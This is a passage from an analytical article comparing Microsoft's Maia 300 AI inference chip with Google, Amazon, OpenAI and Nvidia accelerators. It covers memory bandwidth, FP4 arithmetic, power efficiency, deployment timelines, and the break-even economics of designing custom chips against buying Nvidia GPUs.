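Google calls its accelerators tensor processing units, or TPUs. In April 2026 it announced two eighth-generation versions, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications of both. Google added two more versions in November, including a larger inference chip called TPU 8i Max. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed all four as "coming soon" in mid-November. However, xpu.pub expected the first two to be generally available by the end of the year (*Google TPUv8*).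 Until then, the newest TPU that customers can rent is the seventh-generation Ironwood.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has offered customers the third generation of Amazon's Trainium chip since December 2025, in systems of 144 chips (The Letter Two, *AWS Makes Trainium3 and Trainium3 UltraServers Generally Available*, 2025). At AWS's annual re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026, chief executive Matt Garman said Trainium4 would have 10 times the FP4 computing power of Trainium3, 5 times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, 2026). A year earlier, Amazon's targets were 6 times the computing power and 4 times the bandwidth (智东西, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座*, 2026).

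OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the American chip company Broadcom and presented the specifications at Hot Chips in August. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covered the talk. OpenAI planned to start installing the chip by the end of 2026.

The table uses each company's own specifications. The Trainium4 figures are Trainium3's specifications multiplied by the factors Garman gave. The reading times are for the 40-billion-weight example model at full memory speed.

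| | Maia 300 | TPU 8i | Trainium3 | Trainium4 | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 288 GB | 288 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 18 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | about 24.5 TB/s | 15.4 TB/s |
| Time to read 20 GB of weights | 1.1 ms | 2.3 ms | 4.1 ms | 0.8 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Peak arithmetic, in petaflops | 13.8 (FP4) | 10.1 (FP4) | 2.5 (FP8 or FP4) | about 25 (FP4) | 13.4 (MXFP4) |
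| Power per chip | 950 W | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 700 W |
| Scale-up group | 96 in a rack, 12,288 in a superpod | 1,152, of which 1,024 active | 144 | up to 1,152 | 128 in a rack, 2,048 in all |
| First deployment | planned for 2027 | due by the end of 2026 | December 2025 | planned for late 2027 | due by the end of 2026 |
| Who can use it | Microsoft's services, and perhaps Azure customers | Google and its cloud customers | Amazon and its cloud customers | probably the same | OpenAI |

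OpenAI gives Jalapeño's memory in gibibytes, which are 7% larger than gigabytes. But each of its six memory stacks appears to be the same size as each of Maia 300's eight, so the table uses the same unit for both. Google and Amazon appear not to have published power ratings for their chips. Amazon gives only relative figures, such as 40% better energy efficiency for Trainium3 than for earlier generations.

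Maia 300 has more memory bandwidth than any of these chips except Trainium4, which is due later. It also looks less unusual beside them than beside GPUs. Its balance point is about 770 operations per byte, close to Jalapeño's 870 and below TPU 8i's roughly 1,170. Google made a similar trade within its own range, giving TPU 8i 20% less FP4 arithmetic than TPU 8t but 32% more bandwidth.

Per-chip comparisons depend on what a company counts as one chip. Google's TPU 8i Max has about 20 petaflops of computing power and 17 TB/s of bandwidth, twice as much as the TPU 8i. It does this by putting two chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Its bandwidth nearly matches Maia 300's on paper, but it is probably no more efficient than two separate TPU 8i chips.

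Power is a fairer basis for comparison, and Jalapeño does better than Maia 300 on it. Jalapeño has 16% more bandwidth per watt and 32% more FP4 arithmetic per watt, even though its computing die uses an older 3-nanometre process. For whole racks, the size of the lead depends on how the host servers' power is counted. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put 128 chips and their host servers at about 160 kilowatts, based on what the servers draw in production. That gives Jalapeño about 18% more bandwidth per kilowatt than a Maia 300 rack. The lead falls to about 6% if the total instead includes the 50 kilowatts OpenAI sets aside for the host servers.

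### Why can't you compare peaks in different formats?

Chips usually do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits, so one chip can have several peak speeds. If a company quotes 10 petaflops in 4-bit (FP4) arithmetic and its competitor quotes 10 in 8-bit (FP8), the competitor's chip may well be twice as fast on a model that needs 8-bit numbers.

A chip's FP4 speed isn't always double its FP8 speed. Trainium3 runs FP4 no faster than FP8, so Maia 300 has 5.5 times its peak speed in FP4 but only about 2.7 times in FP8, assuming Maia 300 runs FP8 at half its FP4 speed, as Maia 200 does. Similarly, Microsoft claimed in January that Maia 200 had three times Trainium3's FP4 performance, but its advantage in FP8 was about twofold.

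Amazon's figures for Trainium4 have a similar problem. When Amazon first previewed the chip, it promised at least six times Trainium3's FP4 performance but only three times its FP8 performance. Much of the tenfold FP4 gain it now expects therefore comes from circuits for 4-bit numbers, which Trainium3 lacks. A customer whose model needs 8 bits will see a smaller improvement.

Even two FP4 figures may not be comparable. FP4 formats differ in how many numbers share a scale, which affects accuracy, and some chip makers quote a "sparse" peak that counts multiplications by zero that the chip can skip. Parts of a model may also need numbers with more bits. ServeTheHome reports that Google acknowledged at Hot Chips that not every function can run in FP4. A chip also runs below its peak speed when it has to wait for data from memory.

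### How specialised should a chip be?

The four companies disagree about how many jobs a single chip should do.

Google began designing TPUs more than a decade ago for jobs such as voice recognition and translation, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). It now trains and runs its Gemini models on them. Each new design can therefore draw on years of experience with training and running models, including how older chips performed on models that came out after the chips were designed. The eighth generation has separate chips for training and inference, but each can do both.

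TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood, and Google argues that it can hold a larger KV cache on the chip itself. This helps, but with the example model, 384 megabytes would hold the cache for only about 2,900 tokens. The 20,000-token contract would fill the SRAM of seven chips.

The changes to communication may matter more, because delays add up when software splits a model across chips. In a group of 1,024 chips, Google's older network layout needed up to 16 steps to get data from one chip to another, and the new one needs at most seven. TPU 8i also has a circuit that combines results from different cores, and Google expects it to cut the delay from this operation to a fifth. Microsoft deals with communication delays by putting every chip in a rack one switch away from the others.

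Amazon sells Trainium mainly on price. Its target customers want a lower cost per token than general-purpose GPUs offer, according to NAND Research's *Research Note*. There is now some outside evidence that they can get it. On SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark (formerly InferenceMAX), Trainium3 delivers better performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). Trainium3 has only about 60% of the GB300's memory bandwidth, but a slower chip can still lead on this measure if its price is low enough.

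Amazon also has a chip for customers who want speed. Trainium3SR, launched at re:Invent, pairs Trainium3 with a new chip that keeps its data in SRAM. Trainium3 handles prefill and the SRAM chip handles decode (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon's new Ergo model produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair.

Maia 300 would have trouble matching that speed. At 2,200 tokens per second, each token takes 0.45 milliseconds. Four Maia 300s could read the 55 billion weights Ergo uses per token in 0.38 milliseconds at 4 bits each. But if Ergo had 64 layers and each exchange between chips took 4 microseconds, the exchanges would add 0.51 milliseconds, limiting the group to about 1,100 tokens per second. Speculative decoding could raise that limit, and Amazon may have used it for its figure.

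SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so this speed is probably expensive. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights in total, which take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each. If each SRAM chip held 1 gigabyte (a figure assumed for illustration), Amazon would need 550 chips to hold one copy of Ergo. Trainium3SR was still in limited preview in December.

OpenAI wants one chip, Jalapeño, to do all its inference. Shan and colleagues reject the common description of it as specialised for OpenAI's models. OpenAI tested it on one of its own models and on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. OpenAI also runs prefill and decode on the same chips. Its engineers argue that the balance between the two phases keeps changing, so an operator who separates them will often have one group of chips idle while requests wait for the other. Each Jalapeño chip switches off circuits when they aren't needed.

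Microsoft's plan to separate the phases is a compromise between OpenAI's approach and Amazon's. Because both groups of chips are Maia 300s, software can reassign them as demand changes, which Amazon can't do with a chip built only for decode. Moving the KV cache between the groups also takes little time. OpenAI's choice not to separate the phases surprised Shan and colleagues, because Nvidia and AMD GPUs gain a lot from separation even when every GPU is the same. Microsoft's choice looks reasonable, at least for a service with enough traffic to keep both groups busy.

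Microsoft and OpenAI did not design their chips for training, so they have fewer uses for spare capacity than Google and Amazon, which can rent surplus chips to customers who want to train models.

### Which chips are the most mature?

In August 2026, two months before Maia 300's launch, a Bloomberg article in Business Standard described the Maia line as "widely seen as less mature than its rivals". Bloomberg meant the chips of Google and Amazon, which started years before Microsoft and already had many users.

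The same article reports that Anthropic alone has deals to use a million Trainium chips and TPUs. This could mean a million in total, but earlier announcements suggest about a million of each. In October 2025, Anthropic said it would use up to a million TPUs, and Amazon expected Claude to be running on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of that year. Microsoft had made only tens of thousands of Maia 200 chips by August 2026.

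The gap is smaller than these counts suggest, because Trainium2 is a much smaller chip. It has 96 GB of memory with 2.9 TB/s of bandwidth, so a million of them have about the same total bandwidth as 160,000 Maia 300s. If Microsoft gets the 300,000 chips it reportedly discussed with TSMC, they will have nearly twice the bandwidth of Anthropic's million Trainium2s. Microsoft could catch up with that deployment in about a year of production, though Amazon will have installed many newer chips by then.

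OpenAI is further behind on deployment than Microsoft. In August it had only engineering samples of Jalapeño, and it expected to deploy a limited number of systems by the end of 2026 (Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026)). Shan and colleagues expect most of 2027's production to come late in the year. They say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips at the rack power they report.

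Google is furthest ahead with outside customers, with nearly 100 for its TPUs, including AI companies, trading firms, retailers and universities. It has begun putting the chips in customers' own data centres. Early users of Amazon's Trainium3 include Anthropic and several smaller AI companies, such as Decart and Karakuri (RTTNews' *AWS Unveils Trainium3 UltraServer, Teases More Powerful Trainium4 With Nvidia Support*). Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 outright in 2027. OpenAI is keeping its Jalapeño chip for itself but hasn't ruled out a wider release, according to Roach's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (2026). Microsoft has not named any outside customers for Maia.

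Microsoft has reportedly tried to persuade Anthropic to adopt Maia 300. In July, Anthropic said that chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia would remain central to its plans, but did not mention Microsoft's (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*). Anthropic was also in early talks about a chip of its own.

Outside customers also improve a chip's software, because they run models its designers never tested and report what breaks. TPUs work with PyTorch, Google's own JAX framework, and the popular open-source model-serving programs vLLM and SGLang, but Google's native PyTorch support was still in preview in April 2026, more than ten years after the first TPU. Few outsiders have used Microsoft's tools for Maia 200, so it is hard to know how well those tools handle unfamiliar models.

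### Does Maia 300 use OpenAI's designs?

Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's chip work through their partnership. When the companies revised their agreement in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its access to confidential research methods would end earlier, but the agreement didn't count data-centre hardware as research, so Microsoft kept its rights to that too. The next month, Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's chip and system designs, except those for consumer devices, and intended to build on them. The companies may have changed these terms since.

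Microsoft does not appear to have said that Maia 300 uses any of this work, but the two chips have a lot in common. Both combine HBM4 with relatively little arithmetic capacity, run MXFP4 and keep data in memory near the circuits that use it. Their peak speeds in 4-bit formats differ by only 3%.

These similarities could easily have come from designing for the same kind of model, since OpenAI's models already run on Maia. The chips also differ in ways that suggest they were designed separately. Jalapeño has one very large computing die on a 3-nanometre process, while Maia 300 has four smaller ones on a 2-nanometre process. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño's cores use caches and fetch data they will probably need, whereas Maia's software schedules each transfer in advance.

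The timing also makes extensive copying unlikely. OpenAI sent Jalapeño's finished design for manufacture in November 2025, the same month as Nadella's interview. Microsoft would have made most of the major decisions for a 2027 chip by then. It could have borrowed smaller ideas, or learned from OpenAI's design while it was being developed, but OpenAI's influence is more likely to appear in a later Maia.

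Even with full access to the designs, Microsoft would probably need Broadcom's permission to use circuits Broadcom owns, and it would still have to adapt everything else to its own network and software.

### Can Microsoft catch up?

OpenAI's progress is the best reason to think it can. OpenAI went from hiring its first chip engineers to a design ready for manufacture in about 16 months. First-generation chips are usually not competitive, but on several open models Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that SemiAnalysis had been able to test. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 at peak output.

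OpenAI supplied the numbers, though SemiAnalysis watched the tests in its laboratory. The tests used single requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which are easier to tune for than an agent's long, repeated calls. The results are still much better evidence than Microsoft has given for Maia 300, because they specify the models, the competing chips and the response speeds.

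OpenAI also used AI to write much of Jalapeño's software. Its engineers got three open models running at high speed within two months, and for selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels were 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. The need to write kernels by hand has been one of Maia's main drawbacks since the first generation. If Microsoft can get similar results with AI, Google's long head start in software will matter much less.

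Amazon shows that a slower recovery is also possible. It was behind in AI chips "for quite some time", according to SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, but now beats a recent Nvidia system on performance per dollar. However, The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* still called it a laggard in December 2026.

Microsoft started work on Maia 100 in 2019, well before OpenAI had a chip team, but its second chip arrived late. Shan and colleagues cite Microsoft's and Meta's programmes as examples of efforts that never succeeded despite years of work. That is too harsh on Microsoft, since Maia 200 was already running production services when they wrote it. But they have a point that money and time don't guarantee a good chip. OpenAI could also start from scratch, while Microsoft has to keep its chips compatible with its existing software and data centres.

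AI tools also help the leaders. 智东西 reports that Amazon used AI agents to run hundreds of power-saving experiments on Trainium4 in less than a week instead of months, making one important circuit 30% more efficient. If every company speeds up, Microsoft's relative position stays the same.

Microsoft's competitors are also developing newer chips. By the time Maia 300 is running in large numbers, it may have to compete with Amazon's Trainium4, which has about 36% more memory bandwidth. OpenAI could finish designing its second chip within months, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026). TrendForce also reports that the three makers of high-bandwidth memory have committed their capacity through 2027, which would make it hard for Microsoft to increase its orders if Maia 300 turned out well.

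Microsoft seems to have caught up on specifications, at least until Trainium4 arrives. Catching up as a supplier will probably take several more years, because customers want proven software and a record of on-time delivery. But Maia can pay off without customers like Google's if it runs Copilot and Microsoft's other services more cheaply than the hardware Microsoft would otherwise buy. Microsoft could achieve that while still trailing Google and Amazon.

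## What does Maia 300 change for Nvidia?

The hardware Microsoft would buy instead of Maia 300 comes mostly from Nvidia. When Maia 300 goes into service, it will compete with Rubin, the GPU generation after Blackwell. Nvidia sells Rubin mainly in a rack called Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 general-purpose Vera processors.

### Maia 300 and Rubin side by side

Maia 300 and Nvidia's Rubin both have 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in eight stacks. Maia 300's memory bandwidth is 18 TB/s. At the launch, Deutscher put this at about 20% below Rubin's, which fits the 22 TB/s in Nvidia's preliminary datasheet from June 2026. Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2 TB/s per GPU, which makes the gap about 6%.

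Nvidia had asked memory makers for stacks much faster than the HBM4 standard requires. Chu, Patel and Nishball reported in *Vera Rubin* (February 2026) that suppliers were struggling to make them, and expected the first Rubin GPUs to reach about 20 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The lower speed also has a drawback for Microsoft. Rubin now needs about 9.4 gigabits per second from each data pin and Maia 300 needs 8.8, so few stacks will be too slow for Nvidia but fast enough for Microsoft.

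| | Maia 300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 18 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Peak FP4 arithmetic per chip | 13.8 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| Power per chip | 950 W | 1,800 W or 2,300 W |
| Chips per rack | 96 | 72 |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | 1,728 TB/s | 1,382 TB/s |
| Peak FP4 arithmetic per rack | 1,325 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| Maximum power per rack | 167 kW | about 190 kW or 230 kW (estimates) |
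| Availability | from 2027 | shipping in 2026 |

A Maia 300 rack has 25% more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack but just over half the computing power. Nvidia advertises 50 petaflops per GPU, but that figure includes operations on zeros that the chip skips. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt real models will benefit much from skipping them.

Nvidia doesn't publish the rack's power use. Spheron, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, traces both estimates in the table to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. The estimates are for two different power settings. According to Chu and colleagues, the higher setting uses about 20% more power per rack but raises performance by much less, so a buyer short of electricity would choose the lower one.

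At the lower setting, Maia 300 has 42% more memory bandwidth per kilowatt of rack power. This is close to the 40% that Microsoft claims over "leading GPU-based systems", but the match may be a coincidence. With Nvidia's earlier figure of 22 TB/s, the lead would be only 24%.

Bandwidth also matters less when a request includes a lot of prefill. The next table gives the energy each rack would need per request with the 40-billion-weight example model. It assumes peak speeds, maximum rack power at Rubin's lower setting, and batches of 200 users for chat and 100 for everything else.

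| Request | Maia 300 | Rubin | Maia 300's work per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode only: 200 tokens written, 20,000 in the cache | 55 J | 78 J | 42% more |
| Agent step: the same, but 1,000 of the 20,000 tokens are new | 65 J | 84 J | 29% more |
| Chat: 500 tokens in, 500 out | 14.6 J | 16.6 J | 14% more |
| Document: 20,000 new tokens in, 200 out | 256 J | 198 J | 23% less |

Rubin is faster on the document because it does the prefill in 46 milliseconds, compared with 116 on Maia 300. On these specifications, Maia 300 could have a 40% lead over Vera Rubin only if nearly all the work were decode. An agent's workload comes close to that if the system caches the agent's context between steps.

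Nvidia's own planning figure is more favourable to Rubin. Nvidia plans for 40,000 of the GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts each, which is less than one GPU's share of the estimated rack maximum. The figure relies on Nvidia's MaxLPS software, which manages power so that a site can hold more GPUs than their maximum ratings would allow. If the building adds 20% to rack power, the same site could hold about 48,000 Maia 300s, with 12% more total bandwidth than the 40,000 GPUs. Microsoft could regain some of its lead by managing power in a similar way.

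Nvidia also has a timing advantage. Vera Rubin is already shipping to Azure and other clouds, and Nvidia plans to follow it with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027, the year Microsoft expects to install its first Maia 300s.

### Nvidia's 30-fold claim

Nvidia has reported much larger efficiency gains than Microsoft has. In August 2026, it said that Vera Rubin NVL72 delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 NVL72, its Blackwell predecessor.

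Koparkar says Nvidia tested this by running the DeepSeek V4 Pro model on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis workload made up of recorded coding sessions. The recordings preserve how an agent's context grows, its calls to other software and the sub-agents it starts. Nvidia measured the results on finished chips, which is better evidence than a forecast, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed those results. They also leave out the Vera processor's performance when an agent calls other programs.

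Better hardware can explain only a small part of a 30-fold gain. Rubin has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300's GPU and 2.3 times its dense FP4 arithmetic. But it also uses more power (1,800 watts at the lower setting, compared with 1,400), so both figures nearly double per watt. That leaves a factor of about 16 that these improvements don't explain.

Response speed is the most likely explanation. Nvidia's "up to" figure is for the most favourable speed and, as with Microsoft's sevenfold claim, the ratio rises sharply at speeds the older rack can barely reach. Faster links between GPUs and better handling of long contexts may also contribute.

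An earlier Nvidia comparison supports this reading. Using the Kimi K2-Thinking model with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, Nvidia reports a lead of up to 10 times for Vera Rubin over GB200. GB300 is newer than GB200, so Vera Rubin's lead over it should be smaller, yet Nvidia reports one three times as large. The choice of workload and response speed evidently affects the result more than the choice of Blackwell system.

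Microsoft's 40% claim means little without the same details, because it is consistent with very different efficiencies. Suppose GB300 has an efficiency of 1. If Microsoft compared Maia 300 with GB300, Maia 300 has an efficiency of 1.4, while Vera Rubin reaches 30 in Nvidia's best case. If Microsoft compared it with Vera Rubin on that same workload, Maia 300 has an efficiency of 42. Neither 1.4 nor 42 is a sensible estimate for ordinary use.

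The specifications make Vera Rubin the more likely baseline for the 40% lead. Per watt of chip power, Maia 300 has 3.3 times the GB300's bandwidth and about 1.4 times its FP4 arithmetic, so a 40% lead over GB300 would be disappointing on work that is mostly decode. This argument is weaker if the power of the rest of the rack is counted, and a test with a lot of prefill could still produce a 40% lead over GB300.

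### Is it cheaper to buy a GPU or design a chip?

Microsoft could save money with Maia 300 even if Rubin were the better chip, because Nvidia's prices are far above its costs. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, which means that about $25 of every $100 customers spent covered production, and the other $75 went to research, other expenses, taxes and profit.

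A company that designs its own chip avoids most of that $75 but has to pay for the design itself. This example shows how many chips it needs to come out ahead:

- **Nvidia's gross margin:** 74.8%. This is the reported average for the whole company, and large customers may pay less.
- **Cost of producing a Rubin GPU:** $10,000 (assumed).
- **Cost of producing a Maia 300:** $10,000 (assumed).
- **Work done by a Maia 300:** 75% of what a Rubin GPU does (assumed, based on the chat example above).
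- **Cost of designing Maia 300 and its software:** $2 billion or $5 billion (both assumed).

The price of the GPU follows from its production cost and the margin:

GPU price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin) = $10,000 ÷ 0.252 = about $39,700

Each Maia 300 replaces three quarters of a GPU, worth about $29,800, and costs $10,000 to make. It therefore saves about $19,800 before design costs. The break-even volume is the design cost divided by that saving:

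break-even volume = design cost ÷ (0.75 × GPU price − Maia production cost)

| Nvidia's gross margin | GPU price | Saving per Maia 300 | Break-even with $2 billion design cost | Break-even with $5 billion design cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.8% | $39,700 | $19,800 | 101,000 chips | 253,000 chips |
| 71.5% | $35,100 | $16,300 | 123,000 chips | 306,000 chips |
| 60% | $25,000 | $8,750 | 229,000 chips | 571,000 chips |
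| 50% | $20,000 | $5,000 | 400,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |

Assuming the higher design cost and Nvidia's latest margin, Microsoft would save a little under $1 billion in total on the 300,000 chips it reportedly discussed with TSMC, and almost $15 billion on a million. At 50,000 chips, which is closer to Maia 200's volume by August, a $2 billion design would cost $40,000 per chip, about as much as a GPU in this example.

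The result also depends on the workload. For the document request, Maia 300 does only about half as much work as Rubin in the same time, which raises the higher break-even volume from 253,000 to about 490,000. Idle chips raise it further, and a spare Maia has fewer other uses than a spare GPU.

Nvidia could respond by cutting prices. If Nvidia accepted a gross margin of 50%, Microsoft would need four times as many Maia chips to break even. But Microsoft has already spent much of the money for designing Maia 300 and can't get it back, so it now only has to compare the $10,000 cost of another Maia with the cost of the GPU work that chip would replace. On these assumptions, Maia stays cheaper until the GPU's price falls to about $13,300, which would leave Nvidia a gross margin of 25%.

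Microsoft could therefore profit from Maia even if it made few of the chips. If it bought 500,000 GPUs a year (another assumption) and used the threat of switching to get a 5% discount, it would save about $1 billion annually.

There is no clear sign of such a discount yet. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Lower prices could cause that, but so could expensive memory or the early costs of a new product. The table's 71.5% row assumes lower prices. If the cause is memory, Microsoft will probably pay more for Maia 300 too, since the chip uses the same type of memory.

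### What Nvidia could lose

The work Nvidia is most likely to lose is the computing for Copilot and Microsoft's other products, because their users don't choose the chip. McCallion interprets the Maia plan as Microsoft moving at least some of its AI systems out of Nvidia's ecosystem.

Nvidia's direct loss looks small compared with its sales. Under the assumptions above, 300,000 Maia 300s would replace 225,000 GPUs worth $8.9 billion, and a million would replace $30 billion worth. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its 2028 fiscal year, which covers most of calendar 2027. Its three latest quarters, including the forecast for the current one, total $342 billion, so 75% growth on the full year would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to well over $600 billion. Even a million Maia chips would cost Nvidia at most about 5% of that revenue.

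The larger danger for Nvidia is that other big customers do the same. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. The largest of them are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, which all design AI chips.

Nvidia is becoming less dependent on hyperscale customers, at least by reported revenue. Its other data-centre customers, which include smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Total data-centre revenue grew by 110%, so hyperscale revenue must have grown by about 71% and its share fallen from about 69% to 56%.

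Some of that shift is misleading, because hyperscalers also rent GPUs from the smaller clouds. Nebius, one of the companies now receiving Vera Rubin racks, agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with at least $17.4 billion of GPU capacity. If Maia reduced Microsoft's need for rented GPUs, Nvidia could lose orders from companies like Nebius, which it doesn't count as hyperscale revenue.

Nvidia has also committed $390 billion to its own suppliers, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. At the costs implied by its forecast, that sum would pay for about ten quarters of production. The commitments secure scarce memory and manufacturing capacity, but they would become a burden if several large customers cut their orders at the same time.

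Nvidia is also adding more specialised hardware for inference. It offers separate LPX racks that work alongside Vera Rubin and use chips based on technology from the start-up Groq. Nvidia projects that adding these racks will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models. Microsoft's argument that a GPU alone isn't the best tool for every inference job is therefore not very controversial, even at Nvidia.

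AMD may have more to lose than Nvidia. Large buyers often use AMD as a second supplier to put pressure on Nvidia, and Microsoft can use Maia the same way. Microsoft wants to rely less on both companies, according to the Yahoo Finance report carried by Slashdot.

### Why Nvidia may lose very little

When GPUs are in short supply, Nvidia can sell the ones Microsoft doesn't buy to other customers. Nvidia's new supplier commitments suggest that it expects to sell everything it can make for some time. If so, Maia would mostly change who gets the GPUs, and would affect Nvidia's sales only once supply caught up with demand.

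Microsoft is still buying Nvidia's chips, and is among the first cloud providers to receive Vera Rubin NVL72. After Microsoft launched Maia 200 in January, Nadella said the company would keep buying chips from both Nvidia and AMD, and that being able to make its own hardware didn't mean it would use only that. Azure has also rented out AMD's MI300X accelerators since 2024. Microsoft doesn't publish how many chips it buys from either company, so outsiders can't yet tell whether Maia is reducing those orders.

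Many Azure customers specifically want Nvidia hardware. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity running on Nvidia chips, in a deal that included investments in Anthropic from Microsoft and Nvidia. A company that has built its software for Nvidia's GPUs can't simply switch to Maia servers, even at a lower price. Microsoft therefore has to keep buying GPUs for customers even if its own products stop using them.

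Nvidia's training business is also fairly safe, since Microsoft designed Maia for inference. *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin was the fastest system on six of the seven tests in the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training. With 1,024 GPUs, it trained DeepSeek-V3 to the required quality in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 for GB300. The benchmark has published rules, so this is stronger evidence than Nvidia's 30-fold claim, though Nvidia's engineers had tuned the systems. Older GB300s still produced the fastest result of the round by using more chips.

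But training now includes a lot of inference, especially in reinforcement learning, and Microsoft already uses Maia 200 for some of that inference. Nvidia's chips could still handle the weight updates while Nvidia loses a growing share of the inference done during training.

Nvidia's software may protect it better than its chips do. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) argues that the company's real advantage is the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips. Hyperscalers put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. Microsoft has to build its own systems, software and supply chain for Maia. Nvidia's advantage is smallest for services like Copilot, which run a few popular models at enormous scale.

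Nvidia releases a new generation almost every year, and Feynman is due in 2028, after Vera Rubin Ultra. Even if Maia 300 is 40% more efficient than Vera Rubin, Microsoft would lose that lead as soon as Nvidia released a GPU that improved on Vera Rubin by more than 40% on the same work. A delay like Maia 200's would leave Maia 300 ahead for very little time. Microsoft could still save money, because it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on its own chips, but Maia would then need more electricity than the newest GPUs for the same work.

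### Nvidia's results and the market's response

Nvidia's results for the quarter to 25 October give no sign that Maia has hurt it, but they couldn't have shown an effect from Maia 300. Microsoft announced the chip less than two weeks before the quarter ended, and customers order these systems long in advance. Revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and data centres supplied $107.6 billion of it. Net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

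The forecasts are more useful because Nvidia made them five weeks after the launch. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company expects about $130 billion in the current quarter, more than the $125.1 billion analysts had forecast. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%. It can see its customers' orders, so its managers evidently didn't expect Maia or any other in-house chip to cut its sales sharply in 2027.

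The $130 billion covers a quarter with an extra week, so total revenue would rise by 12% from the previous quarter but revenue per week by only about 4%. The slower growth could reflect weaker demand or limits on how many systems Nvidia's suppliers can build.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have responded publicly to Maia 300. Its shares fell for about a week after 12 November, then rose more than 4% in late trading after the results, but neither move tells us much about Maia. Investors had known about Microsoft's plans since at least August, when The Information reported the talks with TSMC, so any concern about the chip could have affected the price well before the launch.
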